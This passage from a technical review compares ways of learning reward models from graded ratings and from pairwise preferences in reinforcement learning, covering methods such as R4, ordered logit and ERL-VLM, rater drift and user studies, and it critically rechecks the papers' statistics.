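The clearest test of the loss uses fixed sets of simulated ratings, so that only the loss differs. Kharyal and colleagues ran this test on Reacher (a robot arm that moves its tip to a target), Inverted Double Pendulum, and HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner). They took segments from SAC agents trained on the environment reward, sorted them by hidden return into four grades, or six for HalfCheetah, and selected equal numbers from each grade. They then trained a reward model with each loss and a new SAC agent on each reward model, and repeated this training for a total of five runs.

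| Task | Final return, R4 | Final return, White and colleagues' loss | p-value for final return | p-value for learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | -19.9 | -39.1 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.067 | 0.015 |

Learning speed means the area under the learning curve, which is larger when the agent improves early. R4 did better on both learning speed and final return in all three tasks. The paper's text reports a significant advantage on either speed or final return in every task, with p below 0.03, but the value for Reacher is 0.04. The Reacher result is weak because there are two measures per task and no correction for testing both.

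The tables of settings also omit k, which strongly affects White and colleagues' loss, so the test may not have compared R4 with the best version of that loss. Good segments are usually rare, so the balanced data removed a common difficulty for both methods.

### Tests during training

In the second set of experiments, the agent collected simulated feedback while learning each of six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated robots. Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with White and colleagues' method, which they call RbRL, and with three methods that learn from pairwise preferences. PEBBLE relabels old experience whenever the reward model changes and lets the agent explore before any feedback arrives. SURF adds data augmentation and also learns from unlabelled segments. QPA chooses segments close to the current policy's behaviour. A rating and a comparison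 each counted as one piece of feedback, so the preference-based methods used twice as many segments for the same amount of feedback.

The table shows the average final return over five runs, measured with the environment reward.

| Task | R4 | RbRL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker-stand | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah-run | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
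| Quadruped-walk | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped-run | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid-stand | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

R4 had the highest average in five tasks and nearly tied with RbRL in the sixth. On Humanoid-stand, the other methods hardly learned anything.

The paper's statistical claims are stronger than its tables support. It reports that R4 learned significantly faster than all four baselines in three tasks, using a threshold of 0.0125 to allow for the four comparisons. In the tables, only Humanoid-stand meets that threshold. On Walker-walk, for instance, the p-value for the comparison with QPA is 0.65.

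The paper also reports significantly higher final returns than all the baselines in four tasks. The p-values in its tables support this, but they are too small for five runs. On Quadruped-run, R4's final return is 451 (standard deviation 86) and PEBBLE's is 215 (standard deviation 234). With five runs each, the p-value would be about 0.1, but the table lists 0.000. The printed p-values are consistent with about 50 measurements per method, so the test seems to have treated several measurements from each run as independent. If each run is counted once, the printed standard deviations give a significant advantage over all four baselines only on Humanoid-stand.

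RbRL's results are also surprisingly poor. It scored 77 on Walker-walk, while *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* reports averages of 606 to 798 for White and colleagues' reward model on its Walker task. The training conditions differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but much of R4's lead here could come from settings that suit RbRL badly.

These experiments can't isolate the effect of the loss, because R4 also differed from the baselines in how it gathered feedback. It collected more ratings early in training and fewer later. It took a third of its segments from the 30% of recent episodes with the highest predicted returns, and the rest from the other 70%. Half the time it picked the 50 steps with the highest predicted return within an episode, and otherwise 50 steps at random.

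An ablation on three tasks suggests that these changes weren't the main reason for R4's results. In two of the tasks, R4 did about as well without either the schedule or the sampling method. Either one alone was enough to maintain performance, and using both improved it slightly. Kharyal and colleagues also gave the baselines R4's schedule, which left their results the same or made them worse.

The ablation doesn't cover a third difference, the rating scale. In five of the tasks, R4's simulated rater used between 13 and 17 grades for the first 40 ratings and about 10 afterwards. On Humanoid-stand it used 14 throughout. Kharyal and colleagues argue that people also adjust their standards over time, but a person may not be able to apply 17 grades without error, as a simulated rater can.

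Higher returns didn't always come with a more accurate ranking. Kharyal and colleagues measured how closely each learned reward's ordering of episodes matched the environment reward's, on a scale from -1 to 1. R4 scored highest on Walker-walk (0.72) and Humanoid-stand (0.63). On Cheetah-run it scored 0.60, well below PEBBLE's 0.88, although R4's agents ran much faster. The episodes came from training, so each method may have ranked different behaviour, and some sets of episodes may have been easier to order.

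The experiments don't compare R4 with the joint loss of Wu and colleagues, which had appeared a year earlier and also aims to improve on White and colleagues' method. They also don't compare it with the method in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, by Choi, Jung and colleagues, which builds a ranked list of segments from comparisons to learn how strong each preference is. The results therefore don't show that R4 is the best way to use ratings, or even the best way to use a ranking.

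### Eight people and their scales

Kharyal and colleagues also tested R4 with ratings from eight people. Most worked in computing, and three were experts in reinforcement learning. Seven rated clips of Reacher, six rated clips of Hopper, the one-legged robot, and some rated both. They could choose how many grades to use, add a new grade if a clip fell outside their scale, replay clips, and skip any they were unsure about.

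The instructions described good behaviour and ranked typical behaviours. For Hopper, several hops in a row were best, followed by a single hop, then standing briefly before falling, then falling at once. This guidance probably made the ratings more consistent and closer to the environment reward. Raters may disagree more on tasks where nobody has worked out such an order beforehand.

Participants used between 4 and 12 grades, averaging a little over 6 for each task. For each person and task, the researchers took 100 ratings, trained five reward models with each loss, and trained an agent on each reward model. On Reacher, R4's agents averaged a final return of -27.7, compared with -44.6 for agents trained using White and colleagues' loss. On Hopper, the averages were 1,410 and 724. Both differences have p-values of about 0.005. R4's agents did only slightly worse than agents trained with R4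 on simulated ratings.

This is the best evidence for R4, because the ratings came from people, who didn't follow fixed thresholds. The sample is small, though, and all the clips came from agents that had trained on the environment reward.

Participants found the work easy. On a standard workload questionnaire scored from 1 (low) to 7 (high), overall workload averaged 2.05, and mental demand and effort both averaged 2.29. The researchers added the questionnaire partway through the study, so the scores come from only five of the eight people. Nobody in this study gave comparisons, so it doesn't show that rating is easier than comparing.

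Because every draw in R4 contains one segment per grade, participants' uneven use of their scales makes some clips appear far more often than others. Some people gave a certain grade to only one clip. That clip appears in every draw, while a clip that shares its grade with 49 others appears in about one draw in 50. With the settings from the fixed-data test on Reacher (15,000 updates of 64 draws), the single clip would appear 960,000 times and each of the others about 19,000 times.

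The extra weight is useful if the clip is the only example of excellent behaviour, but harmful if the rater pressed the wrong key, because the mislabelled clip is then in the rarest grade and appears in every draw. The reward model may also memorise the clip instead of learning what made it good.

### Learning the boundaries instead

One of the advantages that Kharyal and colleagues claim for R4 is that it needs no class boundaries. The ordered logit model introduced earlier instead learns the boundaries along with the scores. Its formula for the probability of grade i or lower is

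$$P(\text{grade}\le i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(B_{i+1}-\hat R(\sigma))}}$$

The probability of a particular grade is the difference between two neighbouring values of this formula, and the loss is minus its log. The all-threshold loss instead adds up a penalty for every boundary:

$$L_{AT}=\sum_{j\le c}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(\hat R-B_j)}\big)+\sum_{j>c}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(B_j-\hat R)}\big)$$

Here c is the grade received and j runs over the inner boundaries, from 1 to n-1. Suppose there are three grades, training has put the boundaries at 1 and 4, and a segment has a predicted return of 2.

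| Grade received | Probability under ordered logit | Ordered logit loss | All-threshold loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 2.44 |

The losses are similar in this example but react differently to careless ratings. If a rater gives the top grade to a terrible segment, the ordered logit loss pushes the segment's return up with a gradient of at most 1. The all-threshold loss can add a gradient of up to 1 for each boundary above the return, or up to 4 in total with five grades.

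Both models can learn how wide each grade is, which R4 can't. In the formula, a distance of 1 corresponds to a fixed amount of inconsistency in the rater. Training can therefore place the boundaries between "bad" and "good" far apart if the rater rarely confuses them, and keep "good" and "very good" close together if the rater often mixes them up. As with noisy comparisons, the information about distances comes from the rater's mistakes, so it is only as accurate as the assumption about how people make them.

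Ordered logit still pulls segments in an inner grade towards the middle of their interval, but the pull weakens as the interval widens. In an interval 10 units wide, a segment a quarter of the way up has a gradient of only 0.08. Training also doesn't require one segment from every grade at each step, so a rare grade has no more weight than its share of the ratings.

In 2026, Afsharrad and colleagues applied both losses to reward models for language models, but with graded comparisons instead of grades of single items. Annotators compared two responses to the same prompt on a seven-level scale, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The score in the formulas is therefore the difference between two rewards, and the boundaries separate a slight preference from a strong one. The results don't directly show how well learned boundaries work for grades given to one segment at a time.

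Afsharrad and colleagues compared their losses with methods that set the strength of each preference level by hand. Ordered logit with symmetric boundaries had the highest average score in 7 of 12 combinations of starting model, training data and benchmark. The all-threshold loss came first in only one, although it had done best in Rennie and Srebro's film-rating study. On new comparisons, the model that learned the boundaries together with the rewards predicted the exact preference level 29.7% of the time, compared with at most 16.1% for models that had boundaries added after training.

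*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) comes closer to rating single items. Its reward model predicts a probability for each point on a rating scale, and part of its training uses labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for individual responses. However, each label corresponds to a fixed region of the scale, so the model doesn't learn where the rater's boundaries between labels are. Adding the labels raised the average score on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on model size.

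## Scarce good ratings, noisy ratings and the number of grades

An untrained agent rarely does anything that deserves a high grade, so raters grade almost every early clip "bad", and the reward model has few examples of what it should reward. White and colleagues list this imbalance as a limitation of their method and add that longer training may not help, because the ratings can become very unbalanced as they accumulate.

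Whether "good" ratings remain scarce depends on the task. Luu and colleagues used Google's Gemini model as the rater and found that the share of "good" ratings rose during training on simulated tabletop tasks with a robot arm. In household tasks, the share hardly changed because success came only at the end of an episode.

### Batches with a single grade

When every segment in a training batch is "bad", White and colleagues' rule shrinks the intervals for all the other grades to the single point x = 1, which is also the batch's highest rescaled prediction. With three grades, k = 1 and the rescaling held fixed, the gradient is 0.67 for the segment with the highest prediction and 0.42 for the one with the lowest. Training on the batch therefore lowers all the predictions, but it lowers the highest fastest, which reduces differences that the model had learned from other batches. This fits what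 Luu and colleagues saw in a drawer-opening task, where the reward model ended up predicting the most common grade everywhere.

Their batches held 512 segments, so this failure happens mainly at the start of training. If 1 rating in 1,000 is better than "bad", 60% of randomly drawn batches contain only "bad" ratings. If 1 rating in 100 is better than "bad", fewer than 1% of batches contain only "bad" ratings.

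An uneven spread of grades causes problems even when every grade is present. Suppose 90% of segments are "bad", 8% "average" and 2% "good", with predicted returns spread evenly. The interval for "good" runs from 0.98 to 1. At its centre, even with k = 30, the model gives "good" a probability of 49% and "average" 48%, so it barely distinguishes the agent's best behaviour from its average behaviour.

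### Balancing the grades

Luu and colleagues' method, ERL-VLM, makes three changes to White and colleagues' method, two of which deal with imbalance. Stratified sampling puts segments of every grade into each training batch, and weights based on class frequency adjust how much each grade counts in the loss.

Neither change can supply a good segment that the agent has never produced. In the robot-arm tasks, ratings were collected 50 at a time. If 2% of early segments deserve better than "bad", there is a 36% chance that the first 50 include none of them. In the household tasks, Luu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the agent three human demonstrations of each task. They also collected about 1,000 of the 1,500 ratings before the agent began to practise, so those experiments don't test how well the method works when good behaviour is missing at the start.

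Balancing the grades also magnifies rating mistakes. Suppose a rater grades 1,000 clips as "bad" or "good", only 20 are truly good, and the rater wrongly calls 3% of the others "good". There are then about 29 false "good" labels and 20 true ones. Giving the two grades equal total weight raises the false labels' share of the weight on truly bad clips from 3% to 37%. The rarer good behaviour is, the more a balanced method depends on a loss that tolerates wrong labels.

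### Absolute error instead of cross-entropy

The third change in ERL-VLM replaces the cross-entropy loss with the absolute error between the model's probabilities and the label. The label counts as 1 for the grade received, c, and 0 for every other grade, so the loss for one segment is

$$\big(1-Q_c\big)+\sum_{i\ne c}Q_i = 2\,(1-Q_c)$$

The two parts are equal because the probabilities add up to 1. The loss is at most 2, whereas cross-entropy, -ln Q_c, grows without limit as Q_c approaches zero.

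The slopes matter more than the ceiling. *The Fisher-Rao Loss for Learning under Label Noise* (2022) compares the slope of -ln p, which has size 1/p, with that of 1 - p, which has size 1 everywhere. For the rating model, the gradient of the absolute error with respect to x is therefore 2Q_c times that of cross-entropy. Under absolute error, a label to which the model assigns a probability near zero thus has almost no effect on x. The table shows the size of the gradient for a segment near the bottom of the range, with classes of equal width.

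| Model and position | Grade received | Cross-entropy | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five grades, k = 30, x = 0.1 | Lowest (correct) | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Five grades, k = 30, x = 0.1 | Highest (mistaken) | 45 | 0.0000003 |
| Three grades, k = 1, x = 0 | Lowest (correct) | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Three grades, k = 1, x = 0 | Highest (mistaken) | 0.81 | 0.36 |

Absolute error also has a useful property when a rater gives similar segments different grades. If a fraction q_i of the labels are grade i, the average loss is

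$$\sum_i q_i\cdot 2(1-Q_i) = 2-2\sum_i q_iQ_i$$

A model that can output any probabilities minimises absolute error by giving all the probability to the most frequent grade, so the loss works like a majority vote. Cross-entropy instead trains the model to match the proportion of ratings at each grade, including mistaken ratings. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that absolute error is robust to label noise and finds that cross-entropy is sensitive to it.

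Absolute error favors the majority label, which is a drawback when the data are unbalanced. If 90% of labels are "bad" and the model can't yet distinguish the segments, it minimizes the error by predicting "bad" with certainty for all of them. Training with absolute error therefore needs balanced batches at least as much as training with cross-entropy does.

It can also slow learning, because the loss is the same whether the label or the prediction is wrong. In the second row of the table, the label might be right and the model wrong, as often happens early in training. The gradient would be just as tiny, and the model would learn almost nothing from the best segment so far.

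*Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) reports that image classifiers train much more slowly and are substantially less accurate with absolute error. In *Taming the Cross Entropy Loss* (2018), a network trained to recognise 100 kinds of object with absolute error and default settings never exceeded 1% accuracy, which is chance. With cross-entropy, it reached 68% on clean labels and 55% at a noise level of 40%.

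Absolute error should be less of a problem for ratings, because they have fewer classes. If p is the probability the model gives the correct class, the gradient on that class's score has size 1 - p with cross-entropy and 2p(1 - p) with absolute error. An untrained network with 100 classes starts at a p of about 0.01, where the gradients are 0.99 and 0.02. With three grades it starts at about 0.33, where they are 0.67 and 0.44. The absolute-error gradient is largest at p = 0.5, which agrees with the finding in *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning* (2019) that absolute error puts most emphasis on examples the model is unsure about and underfits clean ones.

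### Gemini as the rater

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Luu and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a picture of the scene and a description of the task. They asked it first to analyse the picture and then to give a rating based on the analysis.

They tested ERL-VLM in two simulators, with three runs per method:

- In MetaWorld, a robot arm had to sweep a puck into a hole, open a drawer or knock a ball into a goal. Gemini gave up to 10,000 ratings per task, each for a single image with the robot removed. These segments were one step long, so the reward model didn't have to divide a grade among many steps.
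- In ALFRED, an agent moved around ten kitchens and carried out 20 written instructions, which fall into four types: picking up, placing, cooling and cleaning objects. Gemini saw a sequence of images and rated each transition as "bad", "average" or "good", within a budget of 1,500 queries.

ERL-VLM beat every other method that used a vision-language model on six of seven tasks, counting each type of ALFRED task as one. Two of the other methods computed a reward from the similarity between the images and the task description, and their results fluctuated during training. The third, RL-VLM-F, used Gemini to choose the better of two images. It matched ERL-VLM on the drawer task and did much worse on the others.

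That last gap may depend on the setup. In *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), RL-VLM-F used the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash and succeeded every time on the same three MetaWorld tasks. The measure was more generous, though: the success rate of each run's best checkpoint over five episodes.

Luu and colleagues also tested ERL-VLM on the MetaWorld tasks with parts of the method removed. Each part improved performance, and the absolute-error loss helped most. Balancing mattered most in the puck and drawer tasks.

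The ceiling on the loss may not explain this gain. With k = 1, as in the printed formula, and three equal classes, cross-entropy also has a ceiling, at about 1.5. Absolute error then roughly halves the pull of a mistaken label (last row of the table), which is useful but far from the immunity it provides with k = 30. The code may use a larger k, or absolute error may have helped for another reason.

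Luu and colleagues also tried label smoothing, a common way to allow for wrong labels in preference-based reinforcement learning. It keeps cross-entropy but softens the target. They gave the grade received a weight of 93.3% instead of 100%, and the other two grades 3.3% each. This didn't help on the drawer task, and they suggest that the share of wrong labels is hard to estimate.

Their measurements support that explanation. They had Gemini rate images from a successful attempt at each task ten times, and compared its "bad" and "good" ratings with the simulator's record of success. Gemini's ratings matched the simulator's record 90% of the time for the puck, 67% for the ball and 65% for the drawer. Smoothing that assumes about 7% errors is far too mild for the drawer task, where Gemini was wrong 35% of the time.

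The ratings were also fairly stable across the ten attempts, so many of the errors probably recur on the same images. If a rater consistently calls an open drawer "bad", no choice of loss can correct the error, because most ratings of the open drawer are wrong. A current model would probably make fewer such errors than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which dates from 2024.

Luu and colleagues also tried ERL-VLM on a real robot arm. For each of three tasks, people steered the arm through 50 demonstrations, which supplied plenty of good behaviour, and Gemini rated the recorded images. The robot then learned from the recordings alone. With ERL-VLM, it succeeded at opening a drawer 60% of the time, compared with 37% when the only reward came at the end of each demonstration and 23% when it just imitated the demonstrations. All three methods did well at sweeping a bowl over a line. In the third task, picking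 up a banana, the ratings helped the robot close its gripper at the right place.

### How many grades?

More grades let a rater express finer distinctions, but experiments disagree about whether this produces better agents.

| Study | Rater | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues | One expert | Cheetah | 3 to 7 grades better than 2 or 8 |
| White and colleagues | Simulated | Walker | More grades better |
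| White and colleagues | Simulated | Quadruped | More grades worse |
| Rose and colleagues | Simulated | Walker | 6 grades slightly better than 2 at all five values of k |
| Rose and colleagues | Simulated | Quadruped | 6 grades better than 2 at all five values of k |
| Rose and colleagues | Simulated | Cheetah | 2 grades better than 6 at four of five values of k |
| Luu and colleagues | Gemini | Puck into hole | 2 grades best, 4 worse |
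| Luu and colleagues | Gemini | Drawer | 3 grades best, 4 worse |

The only human evidence in the table comes from one person, an author on White and colleagues' paper, who rated three training runs for each scale from 2 to 8 grades. Practice or tiredness over those 21 runs could have affected the comparison.

The results conflict most clearly on Quadruped. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* also found that White and colleagues' reward model did worse there as the number of grades rose. Rose and colleagues set out to fix such a decline, but in their Quadruped tables six grades did better than two at every value of k and every dropout rate they tried. When k was 1, six grades averaged 478 and two averaged 149. The six-grade results varied widely between runs.

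At least four things change along with the number of grades, and separating them makes the disagreement less puzzling.

Extra grades add information only if the rater uses them. Two equally common grades carry 1 bit per rating, and six carry 2.6 bits. But three grades with the 90%, 8% and 2% split from the earlier example carry only 0.54 bits, about half as much as two equally common grades.

Evenly spaced thresholds favour scales with more grades at the start of training. Suppose a segment's reward can total at most 50 and the agent's best segments total 12. A two-grade rater calls everything below 25 "bad", so it rates all the agent's segments the same. A six-grade rater has its first threshold at 8.3, so it can separate the best segments from those below 8.3. This could help six grades on a hard task such as Quadruped. White and colleagues suspect that their choice of thresholds caused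 the decline they saw there, but they didn't test other choices.

**Empty classes.** Unused grades can reverse the direction of training in White and colleagues' model. Suppose 90% of segments have grade 0 and 10% have grade 1, with the boundary at 0.9 and k = 30. With only these two grades on the scale, training pushes a grade-1 segment at x = 1 up, with a gradient of 1.4. With six grades, the four unused ones are all located at x = 1 and get most of the probability there, so training pushes the same segment down, with a gradient of 2.1. The agent's best behaviour so far then loses predicted reward because the rater is saving higher grades for later. Leaving unused grades out of the softmax would prevent this.

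Inconsistent ratings can't explain a decline seen in simulation, because a simulated rater applies any number of thresholds perfectly. They can explain one with Gemini, which sometimes rated an open drawer "very bad" or "bad" on a four-grade scale. But shorter scales weren't always more consistent. Gemini also sometimes called an open drawer "bad" with two grades, and its ratings were most consistent with three. Luu and colleagues point out that a drawer can be partly open, whereas a puck is either in the hole or not. They recommend asking for repeated ratings of a few examples before choosing a scale.

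The effect of adding grades also depends on the loss function. With White and colleagues' loss, adding grades while keeping k fixed changes the assumed noise. Kharyal and colleagues report that this loss performed worse as they varied the number of simulated grades, while R4 stayed stable.

A simple experiment could separate problems caused by the raters from problems caused by the loss function. People would grade clips once on a scale of, say, eight grades, and the researchers would then merge neighbouring grades to make scales of four and two. Because the judgements would stay the same, any difference between the resulting agents would have to come from how the method uses the grades.

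### Standards that drift

A rater who has only seen the agent fall may call a clumsy shuffle "good", then call the same shuffle "bad" once the agent can walk. This drift follows the agent's progress, so it doesn't cancel out like random mistakes. If the rater gives early shuffles a 3 and later, better walks a 2, a reward model trained on the combined data will learn that shuffling is better.

Raters might even do this on purpose. White and colleagues suggest that a person could give high ratings to rare states to encourage exploration. That would ease the shortage of good ratings, but the rater would eventually have to give the same behaviour lower ratings. R4 lets raters add and merge grades during training, which helps only if the remaining grades keep the same meaning.

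The studies with human raters give little evidence of how large the problem is. White and colleagues' participants gave feedback while the agent was learning, so their standards could have shifted, but the study didn't measure this. Kharyal and colleagues' participants practised on example clips and then graded a stored collection, so they never watched an agent improve.

The best recent measurement of drift in ratings comes from a different kind of judgement, rating ideas for research projects. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate such ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. They did not tell the researchers that both rounds included the same human-written idea. Its average score rose by 0.44 on a 0-to-10 scale, but the 95% confidence interval ran from -0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general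 drift.

Individual researchers were much less consistent than the average suggests. The typical error in a single score was about 1.6 points, and a person's score had to change by about 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could be confident that the person had changed their mind. They also used the first round of scores to tune a system for selecting ideas. Its apparent improvement in the second round disappeared when they corrected for the change in the repeated idea's score.

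Repeated clips could serve the same purpose when people rate an agent's behaviour. If those ratings were as noisy as these scores, the typical error would be about 0.6 of a grade on a five-grade scale. Repeating 13 old clips would then be enough to detect an average drift of half a grade in one person's ratings. Rating them would take about a minute at the pace of White and colleagues' participants. A robot's gait is probably easier to judge than a research idea, so fewer clips might be enough.

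Having two people grade the same clips won't reveal a drift in standards that they share. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), which analyses reviewers' scores of AI agents, points out that such a drift looks exactly like a change in the agent. Regrading an old clip avoids this problem because the behaviour in it can't change.

The same work found that reviewers differed in strictness when they judged matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly at all when they recorded events, such as whether a video froze. This favours defining grades by events where possible. Grades such as "fell at once", "hopped once" and "hopped several times" leave raters less room to vary than "bad", "ok" and "good". There is no such list of events for smoothness of movement.

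Ratings can still drift when a model replaces human raters. *Reliability of AI Agents* treats each version of a model judge as a separate rater because an update can change its behaviour. The learned reward can also change even when the rater doesn't. Chen and colleagues scored one expert demonstration with a reward model after 512,000 and 942,000 training steps, and the rewards differed substantially. That model learned from comparisons, but a model fitted to a growing set of ratings could shift in the same way.

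There is even less evidence on fatigue. White and colleagues name it as an open problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit how raters' states of mind affect the data used to train language models, but says the size of the effect on those models is unknown. It also warns that testing a reward model on held-out judgements can't reveal the problem if they came from the same affected raters. A tired rater who calls everything "ok" would make a reward model that predicts "ok" look accurate. Showing raters the same clips at the start and end of a session would expose this.

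## Ratings compared with pairwise preferences

A rater whose standards have drifted over an hour can often still tell which of two clips shown together is better. Preference-based reinforcement learning needs raters to make only that comparison. The training loop and reward model are the same as with ratings, and the main difference is the loss.

Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that the rater prefers segment σ_1 to segment σ_2:

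$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\sigma_1)-\hat R(\sigma_2))}}$$

If two options have equal predicted returns, the rater has a 50% probability of choosing either one. A lead of 1 raises the probability of choosing the higher option to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. The loss is minus the log of the predicted probability of the choice the rater made.

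A two-grade rating is closely related to a pairwise preference. In White and colleagues' model, the log-odds of "good" over "bad" are k(x - B_1), while in the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds of preferring one segment to another are the difference between their returns. Calling a clip "good" therefore amounts to preferring it to an imaginary clip on the boundary B_1. This saves the rater the time of watching a second clip, but the rater has to remember the imaginary one, so the standard can drift.

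### The case for ratings

White and colleagues give three main reasons to prefer ratings. The first is that a preference carries only one bit of information and doesn't show how much better one clip is than the other.

In the earlier example, three segments have grade 0, two have grade 1 and one has grade 2. These six segments form 15 pairs. Three pairs lie within grade 0 and one lies within grade 1, so the six ratings order the other 11. Six pairwise comparisons directly order only six pairs. With 100 segments spread evenly over five grades, 100 ratings order 4,000 of the 4,950 pairs.

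These counts exaggerate the advantage of ratings, because the 4,000 orderings rest on only 100 judgements. A single wrong grade can affect all 99 pairs that include that segment, while a wrong comparison directly affects only one pair. Comparisons also imply further orderings, since a segment that beats the winner of an earlier pair should beat the loser too. Ten well-chosen comparisons can always rank six segments completely, including the four pairs that the ratings leave tied. A rating in the six-segment example carries at most 1.46 bits, compared with 1 bit for a comparison.

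The second reason is that ratings have an absolute standard. A person who sees two poor clips can't use a preference to say that both are bad. White and colleagues therefore argue that a preference-based agent may get stuck in a poor solution and has no measure of how far it is from the goal.

But the agent often doesn't need this information. If episodes have a fixed length, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy, and White and colleagues' own loss removes the constant when it rescales the returns.

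An absolute standard is more useful for comparing clips from different stages of training. If a program pairs twitching walkers only with other twitching walkers, and running walkers only with other running walkers, the comparisons contain almost no evidence that running is better than twitching.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) analyses this kind of arrangement, in which a single link joins two groups of items. With d items and n comparisons, the total squared error in the estimated qualities shrinks in proportion to d²/n if the comparisons cover all pairs evenly. If the two groups are barely connected, the worst-case error is at least of order d³/n. The error would be smaller for a reward model, which can generalise from one clip to another. Pairing some old clips with new ones can avoid most of the problem.

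The third reason is that rating takes less effort, which White and colleagues tested in a user study.

### The case for preferences

Pairwise comparisons don't require raters to share a scale. If a lenient rater adds the same amount to every clip's value, that amount cancels when two clips are compared. It also cancels if the rater becomes stricter between one pair and the next. Ratings need a correction for differences between raters and for changes in a rater's strictness over time, or an assumption that neither occurs.

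Comparisons can also distinguish clips that would get the same grade, which matters most late in training. If 95% of an agent's clips are "good" on a two-grade scale, a rating gives at most 0.29 bits of information, while a comparison between two good clips can give a full bit. White and colleagues therefore suggest using ratings for fast early learning and preferences for later refinement.

However, similar clips are also the hardest to compare. White and colleagues note that people take longer over them and may answer inaccurately. Many methods also require the rater to choose one clip, so they can't use a pair when the rater can't decide which is better. Some allow a tie, but a tie doesn't show whether both clips were good or both were bad.

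### The study with 20 people

White and colleagues recruited 20 people with no experience of the simulated robots. Seven trained Cheetah to run to the right as fast as possible, seven trained Swimmer to move forward, and six trained Hopper to do a backflip. Hopper's hand-written reward function gives no credit for backflips, so the backflip task came closest to a real case of a missing reward.

Each person used both methods, in random order, on one robot. After seeing examples of good and bad behaviour, they had 30 minutes to give feedback on clips of one to two seconds, viewing one clip at a time for ratings and two at a time for preferences. They then filled in a questionnaire, took a ten-minute break, and did the same with the other method. The agent learned during the session and kept learning afterwards until it had taken 4 million steps.

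The participants gave 14.03 ratings a minute but 8.7 preferences, so a preference took about 61% longer than a rating. On Cheetah, a preference took more than twice as long, which White and colleagues attribute mainly to pairs of very similar videos.

Ratings did as well as or better than pairwise preferences on Cheetah and Swimmer, and the two methods performed about equally on average on Cheetah. One rating run on Cheetah failed, with a final return below -10, while all other Cheetah runs finished above zero and usually above 20. Agents trained with ratings improved quickly at the start on both robots. An expert, who was also an author of the paper, got consistently better results with ratings, but from only one run per method on each robot.

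White and colleagues also report results for the top three participants on each robot, where ratings clearly did better than preferences. They give these results because some people may not have understood the task. But selecting people by their results removes the failed rating run and favours whichever method varies more. The best three of seven draws from a normal distribution average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so a wider spread produces a larger boost. Nobody could select participants this way in a task without a reward.

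White and colleagues compared videos of the best Hopper agent from each method. Both agents could do a backflip, and the researchers judged the one trained from ratings to be closer to what they wanted. The paper doesn't mention independent judges.

The questionnaire asked about mental demand, success, effort and frustration. Participants found giving preferences more demanding and discouraging than giving ratings, and thought they had done the task better with ratings. Yet they liked the two methods equally. One person preferred comparing clips because it was more challenging.

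All of these results come from a two-grade scale. The study therefore compares "good or bad" with "which is better", and doesn't show how quickly or accurately people could use five grades. It also can't test the claim that ratings carry more information, because a two-grade rating, like a pairwise preference, carries at most one bit.

Any advantage ratings had in information had to come from speed. At the average pace, a rater can give about 421 ratings or 261 preferences in half an hour. But if the rater calls 90% of clips "bad", each rating carries at most 0.47 bits, and all 421 carry fewer than 200. Ratings provide fewer total bits than preferences once less than about 15% of clips are "good", which is likely early in training on a hard task.

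### Simulated ratings and comparisons

White and colleagues also compared the methods with simulated feedback, using 1,000 answers on Walker and 2,000 on Quadruped. Ratings beat preferences on Walker with five or six grades and on Quadruped with two or three. This is encouraging because the ratings covered half as many clips. However, the best scale on one robot was a poor choice on the other, and someone without access to the environment reward wouldn't know which to use.

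Metz and colleagues ran a broader test with six types of simulated feedback in ten environments. Six environments were robot movement tasks, one involved a robot arm, and three were driving tasks. The types of feedback were:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons between two segments
- demonstrations of good behaviour
- corrections that improve on a given segment
- descriptions, which score a group of similar states and actions
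- preferences between two such groups

A program computed the ratings and comparisons from the same hidden returns. Metz and colleagues fitted the ratings with the regression loss and the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, using a fixed dataset of 10,000 segments for each environment. They repeated the process with five datasets.

Without noise, both ratings and comparisons produced rewards that correlated well with the environment reward in the robot movement tasks. Other feedback types matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions and preferences between descriptions generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best on Swimmer. Metz and colleagues conclude that the results challenge "the presumed superiority of comparative feedback", but they don't say whether ratings or comparisons are better overall.

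Noise made the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons less accurate, but had less effect on those learned from descriptions. The agents were often less sensitive to noise than the rewards were. How closely a learned reward matched the environment reward was a poor predictor of the agent's performance.

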